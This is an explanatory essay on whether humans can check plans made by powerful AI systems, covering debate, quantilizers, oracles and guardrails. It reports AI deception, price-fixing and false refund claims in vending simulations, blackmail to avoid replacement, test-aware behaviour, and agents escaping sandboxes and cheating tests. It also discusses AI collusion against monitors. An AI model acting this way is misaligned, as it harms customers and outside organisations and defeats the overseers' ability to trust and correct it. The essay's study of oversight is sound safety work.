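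One reader suggested that, before helping, the AI should believe that the user both wants something and understands what it would lead to. If the user asked for a generator, the AI would keep talking with them until they understood and approved of the consequences for society. The same reader considered an AI that works out what the user values and refuses requests on its own, but feared that it might optimise a flawed version of those values, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the user. Either design might well prevent the accident in the story, but both leave the planner to decide which consequences matter. The reviewer would therefore have to trust the planner, whereas people can check a Lean proof without trusting whoever wrote it.

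A standard list of questions would take less work. "How could someone misuse this?" applies to almost any invention, including the generator. Such lists work for kinds of harm people already know about. In 1930 nobody would have thought to ask about the ozone layer, though someone could have asked where the gas would go when it leaked and what it would do there.

### Paying someone to find the flaw

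Another way to get the right question asked is to reward someone for asking it. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, describes a simple version in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding all the bugs in code, but they can judge much more easily whether a bug is real if a language model points to the line and gives an input that makes the program fail. Something similar happened to a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by a human, Alessandro Masullo. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's release, and according to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

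*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, makes this into a contest between two AIs. One defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a human judge decides who wins. The attacker doesn't have to explain the whole subject to the judge. Suppose an argument has 1,024 steps and one of them is wrong. The attacker says which half contains the mistake, then which half of that half, and after ten rounds the judge has one step to examine. In the case of the town that switched its water supply, an attacker would have won by telling the judge that the river water would dissolve lead from the pipes. An attacker might also have raised the danger of the garage generator if the debate had covered whether to publish the design, not just whether it worked.

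"AI Safety via Debate" by Irving, Christiano and Amodei argues that, in theory, if two debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can reach the right answer to a very large class of problems. These include questions about moves and countermoves, such as whether a plan is the first half of a takeover. But real debaters, unlike perfect ones, may not know where the mistake in an argument is.

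Beth Barnes described the *obfuscated arguments* problem in 2020 after experiments with human debaters. A dishonest debater can build an argument so long and complicated that the opponent knows it contains a mistake but can't find it.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two 300-digit primes. Quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, so the opponent knows the claim is false. The dishonest debater then divides the possible factors into a lower half and an upper half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent can't tell which without factoring the number, and so has to guess. The debater then divides the chosen half again. After about 1,000 rounds, the range narrows to a single number that the judge can test. The opponent's chance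 of guessing right every time is about one in 10³⁰⁰.

In this case the opponent could show the judge the quick test. In harder cases the judge may not be able to follow the opponent's reason for doubt, and then the judge has no good policy. If judges accept every argument in which nobody has found a mistake, dishonest debaters will win by being complicated, but if they reject long arguments, honest debaters will lose whenever the truth is complicated, which may be when people most need the AI's help.

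In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and co-authors proposed *prover-estimator debate* to address this. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick an estimate and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. This lets the estimator express doubt without knowing where the mistake is. In the factoring example, the estimator gives each half a 50% chance of being free of factors, given that exactly one of them is. If the prover doesn't know the factors either, it can't improve on these estimates, so the complicated argument no longer helps.

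Brown-Cohen and co-authors proved that an honest debater can win such a debate without needing much more computing power than the opponent. The proof assumes that the honest argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't change the conclusion. An argument supported by many separate pieces of evidence may be stable, but one that fails if any of a million steps is slightly doubtful is not. Some true claims may have no stable argument. The result also depends on a judge who answers the final, simplest questions correctly, and on training that produces skilled debaters. The theorem removes one serious obstacle, but a reviewer can't use it to tell whether a particular plan has a stable argument in its favour.

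Experiments so far give debate moderate support. In 2024 Akbir Khan and co-authors had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. These are large gains, but the judges lacked only the text, and the debaters could show them genuine quotations from it. A judge who can't understand the subject is in a worse position.

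In 2025 Joshua Engels and co-authors studied differences in ability more directly. They had language models of varying strength play four games in which one side tries to oversee or catch the other, and used the results to estimate how well weaker overseers would do. At a gap of 400 Elo points, a stronger chess player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. With that gap, and the best arrangement of intermediate overseers, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 52% for debate, 14% for a game of hidden identities, 10% for finding a deliberately planted weakness in code, and 9% for a wargame. The chances fell further as the gap widened. These games are crude substitutes for reviewing a plan, but debate did far better than finding one hidden flaw, where the reviewer has no critic to point it out.

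Debate also works only if the two AIs remain opponents. Yudkowsky argued in his 2022 list that sufficiently advanced systems could make deals with each other. A planner might offer the AI that checks its designs a share of its gains, and the two might not even need to exchange messages if each could inspect the other's code. Nobody has shown that current models can do this, and it would require systems much more capable than those needed to make debate useful. But the possibility is a reason not to treat a critic's failure to object as proof that a plan has no flaws.

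### Checks for different kinds of output

When neither a proof nor a critic is enough, people can sometimes try the plan on a small scale. This works best for harms that are common and appear quickly. If a drug seriously harms one person in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people will find no cases about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If it harms one in 10,000, the trial will find no cases about 74% of the time, yet the drug would harm about 100,000 people if a billion took it.

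A small trial of a strategy against an opponent may also let the opponent learn from it and respond differently next time. Some plans, such as publishing a design, can't be reversed after the trial, and others have their main effects only when everyone adopts them. Carrying out a plan in stages can help with some of these problems, but the first stage doesn't always resemble the last.

The table below replaces the general question of whether people can check powerful plans with separate questions about different outputs, much as Ngo substitutes one task for another. The last column lists what people may not learn until the output is in full use.

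| Output | What people can check in advance | What they can learn by trial | What they may not be able to check at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Whether every step follows, and whether the statement is the one they wanted | Nothing further is needed | What others will do with the result |
| Program | Whether it meets a formal specification, if someone can write one | How it behaves on test inputs and with a few users | Whether the specification left out something important, and how it behaves on rare inputs chosen by an attacker |
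| Drug candidate | Its structure, its likely targets and its resemblance to known poisons | Common and fairly quick effects, in cells, animals and patients | Very rare harms, and harms that take decades to appear |
| Policy | Its wording, its cost and whether it conflicts with existing law | Its effects in one town or one year | What happens when everyone is subject to it and has had time to adapt |
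| Strategy | Whether its steps are consistent and the resources exist | How the early steps go, and how people respond in exercises | How real opponents will respond, and whether the early steps were also the start of something else |

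## What have the plans of present AI systems contained?

No AI has yet produced a strategy for transforming the world that anyone could review. But AI systems now carry out plans with thousands of steps, and researchers can search the records for harmful steps that nobody requested. An early attempt used MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games that Alexander Pan and co-authors published in 2023, with labels on choices that hurt or deceive other characters or gain power over them. Agents trained to score as many points as possible tended to become more ruthless. Asking a language model to behave morally reduced the harm but also lowered its score somewhat. However, the games' writers decided which choices would earn points, so the result depends partly on how often writers of adventure stories reward ruthlessness.

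### A year in the vending business

*Vending-Bench 2* has a more ordinary setting. It comes from Andon Labs, a company that has AI systems run real and simulated businesses. A model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, haggles with them by email, sets prices and handles refund requests. This takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some of the suppliers try to cheat it. Andon Labs tells the model to maximise profit and says it will judge the model solely on its bank balance at the end. In a competitive version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

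Many models have cheated. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record of $8,018, but *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* notes that it did so partly by deceiving suppliers and falsely telling a customer that it had processed a refund. Futurism reported that in the Arena the model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and that it also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers. Its successor, Opus 5, recognised that price-fixing could break American competition law but later proposed similar arrangements. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 broke 11 truces with its rivals and paid only $8.54 in refunds across six games.

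Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up, because models often misremember prices. In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each can of soda but told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a discount it had asked its current supplier for and failed to get. The new supplier matched the invented price, so the lie saved about a quarter of the cost. The email alone would have looked like a routine negotiation, and a reviewer would have needed the purchase records to catch the lie.

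The table compares seven models. The earnings are averages over several solo runs, and the last column is about the Arena.

| Model | Balance after a year | Lied to suppliers | Fixed prices with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No | None reported |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes | Proposed or joined cartels in all six games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes | No |
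| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes | Considered it about 30 times and always refused |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | None reported | None reported |

The highest and lowest earners in the table are the two with no reported lies. If cheating simply grew with ability, the highest earner would cheat the most. The comparison is rough, because earnings in one game are a narrow measure of ability, but it shows that a planner can do very well in this business without deceiving anyone.

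All seven models received much the same instruction, which didn't mention honesty or the law, just as the user of the Outcome Pump didn't mention the mother's survival. That omission made cheating profitable, but it can't explain why only some models cheated. That difference must come from how their developers built and trained them. It would be useful to repeat the runs with one added sentence forbidding lies and price-fixing. If the cheating stopped, the original instruction would be the main cause.

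Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes Claude Fable 5's plan to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. That is closer to a convergent step than a lie about the price of soda. In another of the company's business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and NeuronFeed reports 4 of 12 for the earlier Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten.

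### Models that suspect a test

Opus 4.8 behaved better than the Claude models before and after it, but earned less. According to *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the model seemed to turn down unethical actions in case the simulation punished them. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused to collude, giving as its reason that integrity mattered more than short-term gain. Although the two models behave alike in a simulation that might punish cheating, they might behave differently where nobody is checking.

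Suspecting a test can also make a model harmless by making it timid. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth on Vending-Bench in November. The model recognised the test and remembered from the original paper how the simulation calculates sales. When a supplier went bankrupt, it suspected a set-up, and it placed such small orders that it couldn't get wholesale prices. A model's conduct in the simulation is weak evidence of what it would do in a real shop, because a model that knows the customers aren't real may cheat them more freely than it would cheat people, or it may behave better than usual.

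Andon Labs has also put AI agents in charge of real vending machines, seven of them by August 2025, in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that these agents put pleasing customers ahead of profit, almost the reverse of the problem in the simulation, and that none made a meaningful amount of money. The agents ran on older models, so the difference may be due as much to the models' age as to the customers being real.

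Financial trouble may also affect an agent's choices. In Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues' *Claude Coke* (2026), AI agents ran small businesses in a simulated economy, and many went bankrupt. The pressure to recover losses could change which tools an agent chose and how often it used them. Some of the available tools were harmful, including access to illegal online markets. This is a reason to worry about telling an agent to make money and leaving it to run a failing company unsupervised. But the researchers supplied the harmful tools, so the experiment tests whether an agent will use a harmful option it is given, and provides little evidence about whether it would invent one.

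### Measuring convergent steps directly

Other researchers have looked specifically for one convergent step, self-preservation. In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 models control of an email account at a fictional company. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. Explicit instructions not to do such things made blackmail much less common but didn't eliminate it. Lynch and colleagues had deliberately closed off the model's other ways of achieving its goals, so the 96% rate applies to a situation that most plans don't start from.

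The same year, Yufei He and co-authors published InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks that test whether a model's answers contain reasoning about steps such as evading shutdown, copying itself, hacking and hiding unwanted behaviour. They suspected that reinforcement learning makes such reasoning more common because it trains a model to get results. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) checked this in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* by giving the tasks to 16 versions of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different points in its training.

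After the model had learned from example answers, 25.0% of its responses contained convergent reasoning. The rate rose to 38.2% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Developers then used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. The rate peaked at 46.1% early in this stage and fell to 11.8% by the end. The final model no longer showed convergent reasoning on 13 tasks where the model trained only on example answers had shown it, and newly showed it on 3. A split at least that uneven would happen about 2% of the time if the later training had made no difference.

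So more training for results did not steadily produce more convergent reasoning, which counts against a simple version of the argument. The numbers are also uncertain. Alparslan and colleagues had another AI model judge the answers, and a second AI judge agreed with it on only 55% of them at the peak. The two agreed on 88% at the end, but two judges who each flagged 12% of answers at random would agree on 79%. The researchers also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model that had learned to think at greater length might have been cut off before any convergent reasoning appeared.

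The study also tested a larger version of the model, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion. Its rate fell too, from 35.5% to 22.4%. Both rates were about ten points above the smaller model's, as one would expect if convergent reasoning grew with ability, though ten points here is only eight tasks. The tasks stayed the same while the rate rose and then fell, so the study is evidence about training. It also concerns what a model writes when someone presents it with a temptation, and writing that a copy of itself would be useful is very different from making a plan that includes creating one.

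### Agents that left their tests

The most serious unrequested steps so far occurred in tests of hacking ability. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given them a test that requires advanced hacking. To measure their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse and had left out the safeguards it uses in public products. The models targeted Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold the answers. OpenAI said they were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation that also found that agents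 were trying to cheat the test.

This incident resembles the paperclip argument more closely than anything in the vending tests. The goal was small and harmless, nobody asked the models to leave the environment, and gaining access to more computers is a standard convergent step. The test scored answers regardless of where they came from. But OpenAI had asked for hacking and weakened the training that might have restrained it, so the instruction and the training both contributed. The incident also doesn't show that human review would fail, since the models, like the Outcome Pump, acted without waiting for anyone's approval.

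OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, across three incidents, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. Each time, the model's task was to find a secret piece of text on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding with the firm that ran the tests, and nobody had told them where they were not allowed to look.

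The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs, even though it had recognised that the system was real. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way to rejecting the idea. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped without anyone telling it to.

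Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, and found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. This assessment is mostly fair, since the models had orders to break into a target and false information about what it was. It fits the runs of Opus 4.7 less well, because by then the model had better information and didn't act on it. The newest model's restraint is encouraging, but as Anthropic points out, these were three isolated incidents, not a controlled comparison.

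On 5 August, OpenAI disclosed two more cases and the UK's AI Security Institute reported others from its own testing (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that the institute's agents, which ran on models from both companies, had taken unauthorised actions online. So this was not one company's mistake, but all these agents were in capability tests, where developers often remove the usual restraints.

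### The uneventful majority

Published reports overrepresent incidents, because uneventful work mostly goes unpublished. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and people routinely give them such tasks. There is no report that any of the agents that translated Bun tried to gain money or keep itself running. If ambitious goals always led to convergent steps like these, even a goal of that size should produce some, and developers would be finding them constantly.

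Anthropic's review found the worst steps in six of 141,006 runs, or roughly one in 23,500. The models in these tests had orders to attack and lacked the usual safeguards, so ordinary office work should be safer. But at the same rate, a million long tasks a day would produce about 43 incidents daily. The review also counted only one kind of step, and would have missed a lie to a supplier.

An absence of complaints is also weaker evidence for the clean record than it seems. When Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, the two it could reach hadn't noticed the break-ins. Somebody has to look for such incidents, and Anthropic hadn't looked thoroughly at its own transcripts before July 2026.

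When present AI systems misbehave, they mostly do so in familiar ways. Inventing a better offer from a competitor, agreeing on prices and stalling over refunds are old tricks, and a model could have picked them up from what people write about business. This fits Cohen and Hutter's view that a system which imitates people will plan as people do, and it means that a reviewer with the right records would know what to look for. But in the Mythos 5 incident, a person would have been more likely to stop than the model was. Anthropic thought that a human participant would probably have realised from the lengths involved that this was no longer an exercise.

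### How powerful were these plans?

Outside simulations, the business plans of present AI systems are weak. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test with real money, AI models think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. In early December 2026, all 15 businesses on display had lost money, a combined $2,742. They had made 12 sales in total, and ten had sold nothing. Models that can't yet make such businesses profitable aren't choosing between routes to world-changing technology, and we can't tell from their failures which route they would prefer.

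The vending tests don't settle that question either. Bensinger's argument depends on how much more likely a plan is to work if it harms people, and a false quote that saves 35 cents a can doesn't help us estimate that for a plan to build a brain emulation. The tests also don't include routes that nobody thought to forbid, because people have forbidden fraud and price-fixing for centuries.

AI has produced results beyond anything people had managed, but the clearest examples are in mathematics. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports Ngo's guess that the argument for danger would fail there, because no step in a proof can take resources from anybody. A business plan could include such a step, but AI systems are still poor at business planning. The worst unrequested steps have occurred in hacking, where AI systems are highly skilled and act directly on other people's property. A commenter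 suggested to Ngo that danger depends on both how difficult a task is and how much it involves the outside world, which would explain this pattern. The trouble could also come from ordering models to break into things, and we can't tell from the incidents so far which explanation is right.

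## What could make a powerful plan safer to use?

Whichever explanation is right, people can reduce the risk by changing which plans reach them or how they carry out those plans. Each safeguard has a drawback, often the loss of some of the ability that made the planner worth consulting.

### Choosing less hard

One option is to stop looking for the best plan. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed this in a 2016 paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a *quantilizer*, starts with a source of plans that people already trust, such as the plans human traders would write. It ranks these plans by score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from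 the best 1%.

Suppose the trusted source produces a particular plan with probability p. If that plan is in the top fraction, the quantilizer produces it with probability p/q, and otherwise never. So no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If h is the harm a plan would do, and is never negative, then

expected harm ≤ sum of (p/q) × h = (1/q) × expected harm from the trusted source.

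If one plan in a million from the source would cause a catastrophe, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. It reaches that rate only if every catastrophic plan scores in the top 1%. A search for the single best plan has no such limit and might pick a catastrophic one every time. The quantilizer's bound holds even if no one can recognise a catastrophic plan. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The person picking will almost certainly get a good apple, even if they can't check any.

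The next table shows the cost, assuming that scores are normally distributed and that one plan in a million from the source is catastrophic.

| Fraction q | Average score, in standard deviations above the source's average | Highest possible chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | No limit |

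Moving from the best 1% to the best one in a million less than doubles the score but removes the guarantee. A quantilizer therefore loses little performance on tasks that people already do fairly well.

A researcher answering readers of Forethought's newsletter said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. If the trusted source is a program, its users can get the same bound without special training by having it write 100 plans and keeping the best. They can only pick a catastrophic plan if it is among the 100, which happens at most once in 10,000 times. But they still need a reason to trust the program. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* also applies its power-seeking results to quantilizers, using a source that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Nobody has a reason to trust such a source, so using a quantilizer with it doesn't make the choice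 safe.

The bound also covers only one choice, so a quantilizer has to choose the whole plan at once. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses each step separately, three steps can make a catastrophe a million times as likely, which leaves no guarantee of safety.

The bound on harm has to be much looser when people want something nobody has achieved. Suppose human experts would write a working plan for fast brain emulation once in a trillion attempts. Even if that plan always scored in the top 1%, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would find it only once in ten billion tries. To find it half the time, q would have to be two in a trillion, and the bound would allow a 500-billion-fold increase in harm. The bound is useful only if catastrophic plans are much rarer in the source than plans that work. That is probably true of plans for running a shop, but not of plans for a technology that no human knows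 how to build.

### Oracles with restricted answers

Armstrong and O'Rorke put no limit on the oracle's search but restrict what it can gain from its answers. They assume that the oracle has unlimited intelligence and the goal of escaping, and that at least one possible answer would get it released.

Their first design is the *counterfactual oracle*. Occasionally, at random, the machine hides the oracle's answer from everyone. An automatic system later checks the answer against what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy, for example by subtracting the square of its error. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down without any reward before anyone reads the answer. Because the oracle earns rewards only when nobody reads its answers, it gains nothing by manipulating the reader. Its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction.

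Armstrong and O'Rorke tested this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would have made without one, plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have made 6 without a prediction, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. An oracle rewarded for accuracy after publication could have answered 10.5 and made it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5). The counterfactual oracle avoids self-fulfilling answers, but its published predictions are often wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people want a warning to turn out wrong, since they hope to prevent what it predicts.

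The design works only for questions that an automatic system can score. If people ask whether a medical treatment works, they must be willing to test the treatment when the answer is hidden. If they ask whether a plan would succeed, somebody must sometimes carry out the plan without seeing the forecast, which is unacceptable if the plan might kill everyone. People could instead ask the oracle to predict what plan a team of engineers would write after a year's work, as long as the team did that work whenever the answer was hidden. They would get the plan a year early, but it would be no better than what the team would have written.

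The second design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people believe are safe. For example, the oracle might pick which of several companies' shares will do best next week, and receive more reward the higher its choice ranks. For questions that are harder to score, such as which research project to fund, people can fund the oracle's choice and a randomly chosen project, then reward the oracle according to how much better its project does. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely, because the oracle can then decide what happens.

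Safe answers can also combine into a dangerous one. Suppose people think any message of up to five bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes ten bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half before the second arrives, each oracle could supply half of a message that persuades people to release them both. To be safe, people have to check and reward each part before asking for the next. A page of English contains roughly 3,000 bits, so a one-page plan would take about 600 five-bit answers, and people couldn't check most of them separately. A short-list oracle can therefore choose well among plans people have written, but it can't practically write a new one.

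Both designs protect people from an oracle that aims to manipulate them. They offer much less protection from the garage fusion generator, because the system that designed it had no goals.

### Separating the roles

When one agent both makes a plan and carries it out, nobody else needs to see the plan. *The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) proposes dividing the work among different systems. Several models write competing plans, other models criticise them, and people choose one with the critics' help. People can reject any plan that the planner explains badly. Separate systems then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline, while others monitor the results.

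This limits what each system can do without the others, though not how capable it can be, and it makes planners put their plans in a form that others can use. Drexler's later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* develops the idea and argues that convergent steps make less sense in a limited task, because a worker who must finish on time and within budget has a reason to use fewer resources. That seems right for building a factory, but a planner might still propose seizing resources if the project as a whole needs them.

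One commenter on Drexler's proposal thought that human decisions would be too slow in a conflict with a hostile AI. The same commenter thought that even well-behaved parts would compete for larger budgets, so the organisation could seek resources though none of its members had set out to. Another, who defended the proposal, estimated that consulting so many models would take 10 to 20 times as much computing hardware, but argued that each dishonest answer leaves a record and that people will stop using models they catch lying. Such records don't help if neither the critics nor their readers notice a danger. Choosing the best-looking of many plans also brings back the optimizer's curse.

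Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, would rely on mathematics as well as critics. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes what would happen after each possible action;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that people will accept;
- a *verifier*, which proves that the plan or system meets the specification if the world model is right, or puts a limit on the chance that it doesn't.

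The proof doesn't depend on how the AI was produced, so the approach could make a plan from an untrusted planner safe to use. Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example of what theory can add to testing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade.

However, the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps has only about a 37% chance of finishing without a model error (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 99%. Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model this well. They argue that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover reliably would need an accurate model too. This shows that such a model could exist, but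 not that people could read and check it. Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, adds that accurate predictions aren't enough, because errors in memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

The specification is at least as difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, where there is none, to level 7, which includes everything people might want in every situation. The user in the burning building needed something close to level 7. Engineers can already write good specifications for narrower properties, such as a robot not hitting anyone, but specifying that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is much harder.

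Recent work on this approach has concentrated on those narrower problems. Dalrymple directed a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop guaranteed safe systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that the agency cancelled a phase of specialised AI research because Dalrymple expected general models to gain many of the necessary skills soon. In May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* set out a revised programme that moved £18 million into tools for mathematical modelling and verification, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also judged that countries had become less likely to agree in time to put powerful AI behind a verified "gatekeeper". These tools could make software much safer, but a gatekeeper protects people only from the planners whose owners use it.

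### Forecasts without a planner

When nobody can prove that a plan is safe, an honest forecast might be the next best thing. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed a "Scientist AI", which estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goal that depends on which of them come true. In July 2026, LawZero, the non-profit developing it, announced a mathematical case for the system's safety in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*.

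The design distinguishes between what people write and what is true. If a website claims that a drug is harmless, the training data records that the website made the claim, and the system separately estimates whether the drug is harmless. Training never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. A separate program, the *guardrail*, uses the predictor to estimate how likely a specified harm is if people receive an answer and if they don't. It withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

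This guardrail could have prevented the accident with the garage generator, because it checks for harm every time, even when the user doesn't think to. If the specified harm was mass killing, and the predictor could work out how to turn the generator into a bomb, the guardrail would have withheld the design. People would also have lost the cheap power, unless someone found a version that couldn't be turned into a bomb.

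*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* argues that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident. It proves that the chance is at most the product of two numbers. One is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones that are about equally inaccurate, and the other is how much training can increase that share. In the paper's example, a mental-health chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If one predictor in 100 would make any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

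The theorem doesn't assume independence, but the conclusion is reassuring only if dangerous errors are nearly this hard to combine. A predictor that wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might make most of the 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly calculate either number in practice. Their argument also doesn't cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by missing data. A predictor trained on everything known in 1930 could have been honest about refrigerants and still approved chlorofluorocarbons.

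Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose the guardrail releases any answer that raises the odds of a catastrophe by no more than 1%. In the worst case, 1,000 such answers would multiply the odds by about 21,000 (1.01¹⁰⁰⁰), turning a one-in-a-million chance into about 2%. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting a total limit on risk and dividing it among the answers. This would help, but the system would have to stop answering risky questions once it reached the limit.

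### When a forecast guides the plan

A forecast of what works can also guide a dangerous plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that a user could turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then acting on the answers. It also warns that asking for plans could bring back convergent steps. For example, a program could generate a million plans, use the predictor to estimate each one's chance of success, and keep the most promising. The predictor would have no goals and give honest estimates, but the program as a whole would search as intensively as an agent.

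If the user in the burning building asked a predictor only how far each plan would move the mother, the explosion would get the highest figure. But the user could also ask whether she would survive, which nobody could ask the Outcome Pump. An honest forecast therefore lets people find out about a harm, provided that their question or the guardrail specifies it. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* concedes that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of giving AI safe goals. It argues that the definition needn't be perfect because the system uses it only to filter answers, so nothing in training pushes the predictor to look for gaps in it. But a user who searches a million plans for the best one that passes the filter may well find a gap.

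Some users will also want to cause harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that advice to someone who seems to be defending themselves might give them enough information to sabotage their opponent. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", so LawZero has appointed a board to help with decisions about such misuse. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor with independent verification and controls on the wider system. These measures restrict who can use the forecasts and what they can do with them, which improving the predictor's accuracy would not do.

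### One stage at a time

People can also limit the damage from a plan they don't fully understand by carrying it out in stages, as in drug trials. Researchers give a new drug to a few dozen volunteers, then hundreds of patients, then thousands, and stop if it does serious harm. Suppose a drug harms one person in 50. If doctors gave it to a million people at once, it would harm 20,000. If researchers tried it on 50 people and then on 500, and stopped after any stage in which it harmed someone, it would harm about five people on average.

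Carrying out a plan in stages takes more time but gives up little power, because it doesn't limit what the plan can contain. It also lets people correct the plan when something surprising happens. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* recommends that plans include arrangements for revising them.

A staged rollout protects people only if harm appears before the next stage begins. Doctors prescribed the drug diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women for about thirty years before researchers linked it, in 1971, to a rare cancer in the women's daughters. A trial that followed only the mothers through pregnancy would have missed the cancer, however many women took part. Waiting longer between stages would help, but nobody knows in advance how long to wait for an unknown harm.

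Reviewers can also look through a plan for steps that can't be undone and examine those most carefully, even when they can't predict the plan's final result. In Wentworth's story, the irreversible step was sharing the generator's design. The person could have run the generator safely in one garage for ten years without learning that it could become a bomb, so sharing the design needed a separate review of what other people might do with it. Reviewers can ask for a reversible alternative, such as selling sealed generators before publishing the design, though someone might open one and learn how it works.

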